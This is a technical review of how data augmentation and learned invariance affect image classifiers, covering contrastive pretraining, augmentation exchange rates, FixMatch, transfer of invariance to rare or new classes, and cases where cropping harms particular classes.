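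The same pattern appeared in photographs. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, a ResNet, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer behaved similarly on CIFAR-10. The researchers then added to each picture a few random-looking pixels that identified it and survived augmentation. The vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which have few built-in assumptions about images, used these pixels to reach a much lower loss, but their accuracy fell almost to chance. The ResNet did not use the pixels and still classified well.

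Later theory has tried to account for the network's design. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that a network of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its design and ignores others, so the representation does not need more dimensions than the data has clusters. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the training samples are not diverse enough in a certain sense, no amount of data lets the contrastive loss recover the underlying structure unless the network's design restricts the possible solutions.

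Calder and Lee (2025) study the training process in *Dynamics Over Landscape* and prove that the SimCLR loss has infinitely many poor solutions, including some that map cats and cars to the same points. These solutions are stable, meaning that a small change to the outputs does not lower the loss. Such a solution can be perfectly invariant only if the pictures it separates share no views, so the result does not contradict the overlap theories. It applies where overlap is missing, and Saunshi's group found that it is missing in CIFAR-10.

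Training must therefore avoid the poor solutions. Adjusting a network's weights for one picture also shifts its outputs for others, usually more for similar pictures. Calder and Lee prove, for a simplified version of SimCLR with one output number, that clusters soon separate once this influence is sufficiently stronger within them than between them. In their experiments with shapes, photographs, text and physical equations, a sharp rise in their measure of this influence always preceded the separation. They do not prove that training must reach the threshold, so the theorem explains the separation after that point better than how training gets there.

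### How strong should an augmentation be?

Weak augmentation links few pictures to each other, while very strong augmentation links pictures from different classes. Zhang and colleagues showed both failures on CIFAR-10 by changing only the crop size. They counted two pictures as linked if any of their views were similar enough under a pretrained network, which is a looser test than requiring identical views.

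| Share of the picture kept by a crop | Accuracy | Links between pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25% | Almost none |
| 8–100% | 75% | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29% | 87.6% between classes |

The theory also suggests why practitioners use crops and colour distortion instead of adding noise. Pictures lie far apart because they have many dimensions, and noise strong enough to connect pictures of two cats would often make the cats unrecognisable. A crop can discard most of a picture and still show a recognisable part of the cat, such as an ear.

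Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, express the trade-off in augmentation strength as two distances in a bound on the classification loss. As augmentation gets stronger, the distance from a view of one picture to the nearest view of another picture in the same class typically shrinks, while the greatest distance between two views of the same picture grows. The best strength balances the two, but both distances depend on the trained network, so the bound does not give that strength in advance.

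Accuracy rises and then falls as augmentation gets stronger. Yonglong Tian and colleagues described such a curve in 2020 in terms of how much information two views share. Their InfoMin principle is that two views should share the information the task needs and as little else as possible. Colour distortion fits this principle when the task is to tell cats from cars, because it keeps the model from matching views by colour alone and leaves the cat's shape intact. Cropping down to a patch of plain fur removes the shape too, and accuracy falls.

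Dubois and colleagues make a similar recommendation, which is to augment as strongly as the labels allow. Applying either rule requires knowing the task. If the task is to name the cat's breed, the views should share its colour, so the colour distortion that helped to separate cats from cars is too strong.

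## How much labelled data can augmentation replace?

The theorems on invariance give the number of examples that an exact symmetry replaces for an idealised learner. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured the equivalent for ordinary image networks in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* They trained networks with and without augmentation on datasets of many sizes, then calculated the "exchange rate", the number of extra real images that would have produced the same gain as augmentation.

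### Measuring the exchange rate

The experiment needed more real images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, so the researchers used CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. They removed duplicates and every image that also appears in CIFAR-10, which left 193,523 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of between 1,000 and 192,000 images. Every run had 60,000 training steps, so models trained on larger subsets did not also train for longer.

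Accuracy rose with the number of pictures x roughly as a power law,

f(x) = a x^(−c) + b,

and the researchers fitted the constants a, b and c separately for each augmentation. If f_aug is the curve with augmentation and f_ref the curve without it, the exchange rate is

f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x.

Here f_aug(x) is the accuracy of a network trained with augmentation on x pictures, and f_ref⁻¹ converts that accuracy into the number of pictures a network without augmentation would need to match it. If a network reached 85% accuracy on 20,000 pictures with augmentation but needed 50,000 without it, augmentation would replace 30,000 labelled pictures.

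TrivialAug was the strongest policy in the main comparison. It applies one change chosen at random from 14, such as a rotation or a contrast change, together with flips and crops. With 50,000 real pictures, it helped about as much as adding 100,000 more. A more direct comparison at 48,000 pictures, which did not rely on the fitted curve in the same way, gave a figure nearer 144,000, so these numbers are rough.

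For several augmentations, the next table shows how many plain pictures it takes to match 48,000 augmented ones, as a multiple of 48,000. For example, 1.88 means that 48,000 augmented pictures did as well as about 90,000 plain ones.

| Augmentation | One altered copy in place of each picture | A new random copy every time |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 0.99 | 1.88 |
| Vertical flips | 0.68 | 1.25 |
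| Random crops | 0.98 | 2.59 |
| Horizontal flips and crops | 0.99 | 3.79 |
| Colour jitter | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| TrivialAug with flips and crops | 0.70 | about 4 |

Adding the mirror image of every picture to the dataset helped as much as having 1.89 times as much labelled data, close to the factor of 2 that theory gives for a symmetry with two members. Other augmentations replace far less data than the number of copies they can make would suggest. The crops here shift a picture by up to four pixels in each direction, which allows 81 positions, or 162 versions with mirroring, but they helped less than having four times as much data would.

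Colour jitter and blur made the network perform slightly worse than it did with no augmentation. Colour distortion was essential to SimCLR, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments it did not improve ordinary supervised training either.

### Diversity and consistency

An augmentation is consistent if its copies could pass for real data, and diverse if they differ enough from the originals for the network to learn something new. The middle column of the table measures consistency, because those networks trained on one altered copy of each picture instead of the full set of originals. Horizontal flips barely reduced the effective size of the training set. TrivialAug reduced it by 30%, so 48,000 altered pictures were only as useful as about 34,000 unaltered ones.

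To measure diversity, Geiping's group made a fixed number of copies of each picture before training. With flips, the value levelled off at about 1.8 after four copies, since a picture has only one mirror image. With TrivialAug, flips and crops, the value kept rising, from 1.31 with two copies to 1.98 with four, 2.86 with eight and 3.71 with sixteen.

Strong augmentation helps when real pictures are scarce. As the dataset grows, real pictures supply the diversity, but augmentation still adds unrealistic copies. The gain from TrivialAug peaked at around 50,000 pictures and then fell quickly. Horizontal flips gave a smaller gain that lasted longer, up to about 350,000 pictures, though that figure comes from extending the fitted curve well past the 193,523 pictures available.

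Whether a transformation is consistent depends on the data. With random horizontal flips, 48,000 handwritten letters were only as useful for training as about 7,700 unflipped ones, because a mirrored b looks like a d and the network was learning to call it a b.

### Networks with flip invariance built in

If augmentation worked only by teaching invariance, a network designed to be invariant should do just as well without it. Geiping and colleagues built flip invariance into a ResNet-18 in three ways. One network averaged its predictions for a picture and its mirror image. Another used a fixed rule to pick one of the two before processing it. The third used filters that guaranteed the invariance.

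On small and medium datasets, the ordinary network trained with random flips beat all three invariant networks. The invariant networks caught up as the dataset grew, so built-in invariance helped more with more data, while augmentation helped less. Similarly, Bietti and colleagues found in theory that the full gain from a symmetry appears only in large samples. But this delay does not explain why augmentation did better on small datasets, since both approaches used the same symmetry.

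Another experiment suggests that augmentation can help even when the invariance is irrelevant to the task. The researchers took one picture from each CIFAR-10 class and made ten new classes, each consisting of one picture rotated to many angles. The model had to identify which picture a new rotated version came from. The test images were only rotated, never mirrored or cropped, but training on flips and crops still improved accuracy. Crops, which produce many more distinct copies, improved it greatly.

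### Useful randomness

Their explanation is that augmentation also adds randomness to training. Each training step uses a different batch of pictures, so the weight adjustments vary. Without augmentation, this variation fades late in training as the network overfits. With augmentation, the variation persists because the network sees a new version of each picture every time.

Many researchers associate random training with "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and flat solutions with better generalisation. Geiping's group measured flatness as the distance they could move the weights in random directions before the loss on the original pictures reached 1, so a larger distance means a flatter solution. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

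| Training | Variation between batches at the end | Flatness |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Random flips and crops | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| TrivialAug with flips and crops | 31.3 | 20.1 |
| Four fixed flipped and cropped copies, always in the same batch | 10.3 | 8.2 |

The network in the last row also trained on altered pictures, but always on the same four copies of each, side by side. Its solution was less flat than that of the network trained without augmentation. The extra flatness therefore seems to come from the random draws rather than from the altered pictures themselves.

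The evidence that flatness causes the gain is weaker. Among the milder augmentations, flatter solutions were associated with higher exchange rates, but TrivialAug did not fit the pattern. When the researchers repeated the measurement with a different network on CIFAR-100, random flips and crops left both the variation and the flatness almost unchanged.

### Corrupted pictures

The exchange rates so far come from test pictures much like the training pictures. The same networks were also tested on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 pictures with common kinds of damage, such as blur. On this test, TrivialAug with flips and crops had no exchange rate above about 3,000 training pictures, because the fitted curve for networks without augmentation never reached the same accuracy, even with an unlimited supply of clean CINIC-10 pictures.

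The ranking of augmentations changed too. Blur hurt performance on clean pictures, but on damaged ones it helped more than any amount of extra clean data. The exchange rate for horizontal flips with crops fell from 3.79 to 0.25, so a network trained on 48,000 pictures with flips and crops did about as well on damaged pictures as one trained on 12,000 without them. The exchange rate therefore depends on both the augmentation and the test set. Imitating an expected distribution shift can help more than collecting more data, but this requires knowing roughly what the shift will be.

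### Many pictures, few labels

In these experiments, augmentation on clean pictures reduced the labelled data needed by at most about three quarters. The reduction can be much larger when the learner also has many unlabelled pictures.

Chen and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training SimCLR on ImageNet without labels and then fine-tuning the network on 1% of the labels, about 13 images per class. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five classes the network scores highest. It is therefore higher than the top-1 accuracy in the earlier section on SimCLR, which counts only the highest-scoring class.

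| Network | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels only | 48.4% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR first | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50 four times as wide, SimCLR first | 85.8% | 92.6% |

The network trained with labels only was a strong baseline, because its designers had searched extensively for good settings, including the augmentation. The 27-point gain with 1% of the labels therefore measures the value of applying augmentation to all of ImageNet instead of only the labelled 1%, rather than the value of augmentation over no augmentation. With ten times as many labels, the gain shrinks to about 7 points. The wide network adds another 10 points at 1%, but without an equally wide network trained with labels only, we can't tell how much of that is due to SimCLR and how much to size.

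### FixMatch: a weak copy to guess, a strong copy to learn

SimCLR uses the unlabelled pictures first and the labels afterwards. Semi-supervised learning uses both at once. A well-known example is FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) introduced in *FixMatch*. It trains on labelled pictures in the usual way and processes each unlabelled picture as follows:

1. It makes a weakly altered copy, mirrored half of the time and shifted by up to 12.5%, and computes the network's class probabilities for it.
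2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the picture's temporary label, or pseudo-label. Otherwise the picture adds nothing to the loss at this step.
3. It makes a strongly altered copy, with heavy random distortions and a blanked-out patch, and trains the network to give that copy the pseudo-label.

Suppose the network gives the weak copy of a photograph a 97% probability of being a cat, but gives the strong copy only 40%. The loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92, and training raises the probability of "cat" for the strong copy. If the weak copy had scored 80%, below the threshold, the program would have skipped the picture. Few pictures pass the threshold at first, and more pass later, so the network learns from the easy ones first.

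The method needs both weak and strong copies. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the full method reached about 95% accuracy. Using strong copies for the guesses made training diverge early, probably because the guesses were too unreliable. Using unaltered pictures for the guesses made the network overfit to its own pseudo-labels. With weak copies in step 3 as well, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. A copy that barely differs from the one used for the guess gives the network little to learn.

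FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five selections of labelled pictures, was 94.9% with 25 labels per class and 88.6% with four. Pseudo-labelling, which doesn't use strongly augmented copies of the pictures, reached 50.2% with 25 labels per class. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch reached about 50% with four labels per class.

Sohn and colleagues also tried a single labelled picture per class. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%, with a median of 64%, depending heavily on which ten pictures had labels. When the labelled pictures were typical of their classes, the median was 78%. When they were outliers, the network did no better than guessing. Identifying the typical pictures required models trained on all the labels, so this is not a practical way to choose them.

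### Results from 2025 and 2026

By 2026, networks needed far fewer labels and relied less on hand-made augmentation. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) compares methods, again with 1% of ImageNet's labels. I-JEPA and data2vec had the best single-guess accuracy, 73.3%, against 48.3% for the standard-width SimCLR network in 2020. Both learn by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a picture, without matched augmented views. Among the methods that use such views, SimCLR v2, a larger successor to SimCLR, reached 70.2% and iBOT 69.7%.

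The networks differ in size, which favours the two leaders. On vision transformers of the same size, iBOT scored 69.7%, I-JEPA scored 68.9%, and a new variant of I-JEPA by Giakoumoglou and colleagues scored 70.1%. Pretraining therefore reduced the need for labels about equally with and without hand-made views.

The strongest few-shot results use text. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on frozen networks for 11 datasets, including pets, cars, aircraft, textures and satellite images. One network, PE-Core-L, had learned from images paired with text, so it could also represent class names. Another, DINOv3, had learned from images alone.

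| Labelled pictures per class | PE-Core-L with class names | DINOv3 without text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8% | not possible |
| 1 | 87.1% | 62.0% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| 16 | 91.4% | 86.2% |

Bensaid and colleagues also calculate how many labelled pictures a class name is worth. If the pictures of a class scatter around its true centre with variance σ², and the representation of the class name misses that centre with variance τ², the name counts as σ²/τ² extra pictures. For example, if σ² is 4 and τ² is 1, the name is worth four pictures. They estimate that the name is worth four to eight pictures for networks that learned to match pictures with text, which is why it matters so much when there is one picture per class and much less when there are 16.

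Augmentation plays a small part at this stage. The researchers made ten randomly cropped and flipped copies of each labelled picture but averaged the loss over them, so the ten copies counted as one picture. Most of the accuracy comes from pretraining. DINOv3's pretraining included matching augmented views, while PE-Core-L's also relied on text.

Text can matter even more for particular tasks. *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?* (2026) tests networks on recognising 1,000 wine labels from one example each. Without further training, SigLIP 2, which learned from pictures and text, identified 94.7% correctly, and an early DINO network identified 34.1%. The DINO network was smaller and older, so the kind of training does not account for the whole gap. Still, wine labels differ largely in their printed words, which training on captions probably helps a network recognise.

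Pretraining has also reduced the value of methods like FixMatch. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) adapted two pretrained networks, CLIP and DINOv2, using 1 to 80 labels per class, to tasks that included recognising textures, grading eye disease and counting objects. Adjusting a small part of CLIP on the labelled pictures alone gave an average accuracy of 55.7%, while FixMatch, which also used thousands of unlabelled pictures, gave 53.7%. For DINOv2 the figures were 56.0% and 47.6%.

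Unlabelled images did help in some cases. With two labels per class on satellite images, FixMatch raised CLIP's accuracy from 72.1% to 77.4%. A later method, SoftMatch, beat labelled-only training on average for CLIP, though not for DINOv2. The researchers suspect that wrong pseudo-labels damage what the network learned in pretraining. Their remedy combines pseudo-labels from several pretrained networks and reached about 61% accuracy on average.

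### Few labels are not few pictures

All of these results use few labels but many images. In the 1% test, SimCLR had 99 unlabelled images for every labelled one. FixMatch trained on 50,000 images, 40 of them labelled, and DINOv3 trained on 1.689 billion images before it received any labels. A laboratory with only 1,000 labelled scans is in the same position as Geiping's smallest networks, unless a pretrained network suits its scans.

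*Position* argues that unlabelled pictures still carry human supervision, because people decide which pictures to take, how to frame them and which ones to put in a dataset. Deleting ImageNet's labels, for example, does not undo the selection made by paid workers.

Augmentation that matches two crops of an image assumes that both show the same thing. This is usually true of a photograph with one object in the middle. In a street scene, one crop may show a bicycle and the other a shop window, and matching them wrongly trains the network to represent them alike. *Position* reports that DINO-type networks became less accurate on ImageNet when their training data was expanded with more general pictures that did not centre on one object.

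## Does invariance learned on common classes carry over to rare or new ones?

Suppose a network trains on thousands of photographs of cats at every angle but only five of pangolins, all upright, and learns to recognise tilted cats. If it has learned that rotation does not matter, it should also recognise a tilted pangolin. If it has learned only what a cat looks like at each angle, the cat photographs do not help it with pangolins. Its score on cats would be the same either way, so telling the two possibilities apart requires testing it on tilted pangolins.

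Few-shot learning of new classes depends on invariance carrying over from the base classes. The stored templates of i-theory guarantee this for reversible changes such as rotation, but ordinary training has no step that guarantees it. A program can rotate photographs of a new class, such as pangolins, but no simple program can show the animal's other side or move it from a forest to a living room. For changes like these, examples of the variation have to come from other classes.

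### Rare characters

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether invariance carries over from common classes to rare ones in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of small pictures of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. Of the 7,864 training pictures, the largest class had 4,828, the second largest had about 1,200, and more than a third of the classes had the minimum of 5. Researchers call such small classes tail classes. The team built 30 of these training sets, each with the characters randomly reordered by class size, so that the results wouldn't depend on which characters were rare.

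They made three versions of the data. In one, they rotated each picture by a random angle. In another, they replaced the black background with a random shade of grey, and in the third they thickened or thinned the strokes. Unlike in augmentation, they changed each picture only once and kept that change fixed throughout training. In the rotated version, a class with five pictures therefore had only five angles.

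To measure invariance, the researchers transformed test pictures and recorded how much the network's predicted probabilities changed. Their measure, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over many pictures of

Σⱼ P(j | x) log [ P(j | x) / P(j | x′) ],

where x is a picture, x′ is a transformed version of it, and P(j | x) is the probability that the network gives to class j. A perfectly invariant network scores 0. If there are two classes and a turn changes the probabilities from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the score for that picture is 0.23.

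For all three kinds of change, the score rose as classes got smaller, so the network was less invariant for rare characters. Rebalancing, here drawing all classes equally often in the last part of training, lowered the score but did not remove the trend. Rebalancing repeats the same five rotated pictures more often without adding new angles.

Small classes also contain fewer different characters, which might have caused the trend. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving every class five original characters and making the larger classes by transforming those five repeatedly. The trend remained, so the network's invariance for a class depended largely on how many transformed pictures of that class it had trained on, even though the other classes had been transformed in the same ways.

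### Generating the missing variety

Their remedy, generative invariance transfer, learns the transformation and applies it to the rare classes. They train a generator, a network that produces altered versions of an input picture, on the whole dataset without class labels. The input picture already shows which character it is, so the generator only has to learn what may vary, and the large classes supply most of the examples of that. During classifier training, the generator alters some of the pictures from small classes, and the altered pictures keep their original labels.

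The table gives accuracy averaged equally over classes. The last column shows accuracy with the true transformation used as ordinary augmentation, which is possible only when that transformation is known.

| Dataset | Rebalancing alone | With generated copies | With the true transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, varied background | 42.2% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| Characters, varied strokes | 39.5% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
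| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% | not known |
| CIFAR-10, made unequal | 74.3% | 77.3% | not known |
| CIFAR-100, made unequal | 41.0% | 42.7% | not known |

The generator also made the network's invariance more even across classes of different sizes. On the characters with varied backgrounds, the generator worked better than the true transformation, perhaps because it had also learned natural variation in the handwriting.

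Zhou and colleagues did not test the method on rotation, because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate pictures. Generated pictures are worse than real ones, so the method can harm large classes that already have enough variety. On the traffic signs, altering pictures from every class, instead of only classes with fewer than 25, cut accuracy from 75.2% to 66.2%. On iNaturalist, a collection of more than 8,000 species, the method gave no gain. RandAugment, a standard mix of hand-designed changes, did slightly better than the generator on both CIFAR datasets when the classifier used the ordinary loss, so a learned transformation is most useful when nobody can specify the right one by hand.

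### A digit without its upright pose

The tail classes in these experiments had few examples of any kind. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, removed only one pose of one class. They rotated every MNIST digit to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and trained networks on all the images except the upright ones of a single digit, such as the 5. The training set still contained thousands of 5s at the other seven angles, and the other nine digits at all eight. A network that had learned to ignore rotation would recognise an upright 5.

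A multilayer perceptron (a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer), a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did nearly as well on new pictures in familiar poses as on the training pictures, but much worse on the missing pose. Some networks generalise suddenly, long after they have fitted their training data, but these did not, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data. Sampling more angles did help, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

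Their explanation uses the theory of infinitely wide networks. Under standard assumptions, such a network behaves like kernel regression, which makes predictions based on similarity to the training pictures. The network's design fixes the measure of similarity before training. Showing the network 3s and 7s at every angle adds labelled pictures, but it cannot make an upright 5 more similar to a tilted 5.

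The prediction for the missing pose then depends mostly on which training pictures lie nearby. Perin and Deny illustrate this with two classes arranged as circles of points, one above the other, where moving around a circle corresponds to rotation. Suppose each circle has a radius of 1, the gap between them is 0.5, and the points on one circle sit midway between those on the other. With eight angles, the missing point's nearest neighbour in its own class is 0.77 away, but the nearest point of the other class is only 0.63 away. With 16 angles, the distances are 0.39 and 0.54, so the nearest point has the right label. The nearest point also has the right label with eight angles if the gap is widened to 1, because the distances are then 0.77 and 1.07.

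This is why the theory predicts success only when the classes are well separated and the angles are dense. The network then succeeds by interpolating between neighbouring poses, without any help from the other classes. Real digits can be poorly separated, since an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. In both the theory and the experiments, accuracy improved gradually as angles were added, with no jump that would suggest the network had found the general rule.

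Building the symmetry into the network avoids the problem. A convolutional network that averages its last layer over all positions is exactly invariant to shifts, and the theory correctly predicts zero error for a position missing from the training data. The same network is not guaranteed to be invariant to rotations. The proofs that ensembles become equivariant don't cover this case, because they require a training set that contains every picture in every orientation.

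The theory is exact only for networks whose similarity measure stays fixed during training. In real networks it changes, and Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out that the symmetry would transfer with other networks or richer data. Their trained networks followed the theory well, but only on handwritten digits.

### Networks that did carry invariance to new objects

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, found much better transfer. They trained seven convolutional networks to classify 3D models from ten classes, such as benches, buses and knives, rendered as plain grey objects on a black background. During training, they randomly changed one factor: rotation in the picture plane, size, position, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. They then tested the networks on ten new classes, including chairs,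 guitars and cars.

In the main test, a network received a picture of a new object and five candidates, one of which showed the same object under another random transformation. The program chose the candidate whose representation was most similar to that of the original picture. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. The networks reached about 90% for every factor except viewpoint, where they reached about 70%. Training on 50 objects, five per class, worked as well as training on thousands. On photographs of real objects from another collection, accuracy for viewpoint fell to about 60%.

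Training on one transformation taught the networks to ignore it on objects they had never trained on, but did not teach them to ignore transformations in general. Networks trained on shifted objects did no better with rotated ones than networks trained without any transformations. Only with brightness and contrast did training on one help with the other.

Several design differences help explain why this result looks so unlike Perin and Deny's. Biscione and Bowers varied all their training classes in the same way, so pose carried no information about the class. In Perin and Deny's training set, no upright picture showed a 5, so a network could use uprightness as evidence against a 5.

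The tests also differ in difficulty. Matching two pictures of one object against four random alternatives requires only that their representations be closer to each other than to those of the alternatives. Perin and Deny required the network to choose the right name out of ten, using a decision rule learned without the missing pose. A representation can carry over to new classes even when the classifier on top of it does not.

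Biscione and Bowers did not ask the network to name new classes, because teaching it the names would mean training it again, which could erase the invariance. Their result therefore shows that invariance can transfer to new classes inside a network, but leaves open whether the transfer survives in a working classifier. It also suggests that training can usefully change how a network measures similarity, which the fixed-kernel theory rules out.

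Some networks can extend an invariance beyond the range of changes used in training. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify 3D objects given as lists of point coordinates. Training used only small rotations, shifts or rescalings, but the networks stayed approximately invariant to larger ones in the test. A transformer computes something close to dot products between points, which do not change when the whole object rotates, so it can easily express invariance to rotation. Stretching and shearing change the angles within an object, and the transformers learned invariance to them much less well. All the classes tested had varied in training, so the experiment does not show whether the invariance would carry over to a class without such variation.

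### Large pretrained networks

Pretraining on millions of pictures might teach networks the general rule that small networks miss. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) tested 11 pretrained networks, including CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, and a SimCLR network. They rendered 2,700 objects from 54 classes in front of real backgrounds and controlled the pose, size, position, background and colour of the light.

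After fine-tuning on objects in one standard setting, the networks named 83% of new objects correctly in that setting. Changing the pose lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points on average, while changing the background lowered it by 22, the size by 20, the position by 6 and the colour of the light by 3. The researchers suggest that ordinary augmentation explains the difference, since it imitates changes of position and light much better than changes of pose.

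They then let one factor vary in training for half of the classes. The other classes lagged behind these by 50 points on average, and only those very similar to the varied classes gained, which suggests that the networks had not learned a general rule. The gap was as large when the factor was the colour of the light, although unfamiliar light had lowered scores by only 3 points when no class varied in training.

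The likely reason is the one suggested above for the upright digits. If coloured light appears only with certain classes, a network can learn to treat it as a sign of those classes, and it will then misclassify everything else under that light. Varying only some classes can therefore be worse than varying none. Larger pretraining sets made the networks more robust when no class varied in fine-tuning, but they barely changed this gap. For ResNet-50, it was 45 points after pretraining on 1.2 million pictures and 47 after 14 million.

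### Objects in unusual poses

People seem to manage this transfer easily. Perin and Deny point out that a child handles toys from every side but sees heavy furniture from only a few, yet we expect the child to recognise an overturned sofa. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and networks on 147 pictures of 3D models, some upright and others rotated. Each picture came with a choice between the right name and a wrong one, so guessing would give 50%.

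| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The choice of pictures was somewhat unfair to the networks, because nearly half of the turned objects were ones that another network had misnamed. On the remaining turned objects, the five networks still averaged only 80%, while people were almost perfect. Even the best of the five, which had learned from 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, scored only 70.1% on all the turned objects.

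People needed time, which suggests that they process an image further after the first glance, while an image network takes the same number of steps for every picture. Even when hurried, people made different mistakes from the networks. The networks called a stretcher a matchstick, apparently because of its legs, whereas people relied more on the overall shape.

The language models in the table date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do. Gemini's score shows that a network can match people on this test, but doesn't explain how. Its training data may have contained more rotated objects, or even the object models used in the test, which were available online.

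Augmentation does not easily make networks better at recognizing objects in unusual poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) argues that augmentation would require a very large number of real pictures of objects in such poses, which are hard to collect. Ollikka and colleagues report that networks trained on rotated pictures handle rotation in the picture plane well but still perform poorly when an object turns in depth.

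Training on several real views of a scene is more promising. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a network that receives pictures of one scene from different positions and learns to predict the depth of each point and the camera's location. In their test, two pictures show one object from different viewpoints, a third shows a different object, and the viewer has to pick the odd one out. Some of the objects are invented shapes, so the viewer can't solve those cases by recognising a familiar class.

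On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 without any training on the test, and people scored 78.9, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2, which learned from augmented single pictures, scored 28.5. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so the ability must come from the later layers and their training on multiple views.

Training on multiple views was not sufficient by itself, since three other networks with similar training fell short of people. VGGT and DINOv2 also differ in more than their training data. DINOv2 represents each picture separately, and the researchers then compared the representations, whereas VGGT processes two pictures together and can match points between them. VGGT can therefore recognise a new object from another side without giving the two pictures the same representation.

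## When does invariance remove information the task needs?

A network that ignored rotation would recognise an upright 5 even if it had trained only on tilted ones, but it could not tell a 6 from a 9. Suppose the ten digits are equally common, the 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, and the training program turns every digit by a random angle, with all angles equally likely. A picture of a 6 or 9 is then equally likely to carry either label. The network's best prediction is 50% for each, so it gets half of these digits right, and its average loss on them can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall accuracy is still 90%.

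Smaller or rarer turns do less damage. With turns of up to 30 degrees either way, no copy of a 6 looks like a copy of a 9. The copies first match when the turns reach 90 degrees, because a 6 turned clockwise then looks like a 9 turned anticlockwise. If the program turns digits upside down only one time in ten, nine out of ten pictures that look like an upright 6 come from a 6, so a well-trained network still predicts 6, with 90% confidence.

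Invariance can do harm even when the transformation leaves every label correct. A yellow tulip is still a tulip after colour distortion, so a network that only has to name the flower loses nothing it needs, but somebody who later uses its representation to sort tulip varieties needs the colour. A mirrored chest X-ray of a broken rib still shows a broken rib. But mirroring puts the heart on the wrong side, which is a real condition called dextrocardia, and a network that ignores mirroring cannot detect it. A network that ignores position cannot report which lung contains a shadow. Tests on the original task can reveal wrong labels, but not the loss of information that only a later task needs.

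### Classes that cropping hurts

Cropping can make labels wrong too. A crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, and ImageNet has a separate class for wheels.

In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet five times with random crop and resize and five times with a fixed centre crop. Random cropping raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%. But when they compared each network of one kind with each network of the other, an average of 12.3% of classes did worse with random cropping. Accuracy fell by 22 percentage points for "cassette player" and by 21 for "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. The researchers looked for a pattern among the affected classes but found none.

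The figure of 12.3% probably overstates how many classes cropping reliably hurts. Each class has only 50 test pictures, so the 22-point drop for cassette players amounts to 11 pictures, and a class can easily do worse by one or two pictures by chance. Only 17 of the 1,000 classes did worse in more than 70% of the 25 comparisons. "Cassette player" and "maillot" did worse in all 25.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured the effect with more runs, averaging 20 ResNet-50 networks at each crop strength. As they lowered the smallest allowed crop from 100% of the picture to 8%, the usual setting, average accuracy across classes rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

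The harm depended on the network. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, cropping failed to improve 4.5% of the classes for ResNet-50, 1.0% for a small vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that contains no assumption about images, also caused uneven harm, failing to improve 30% of the classes for ResNet-50.

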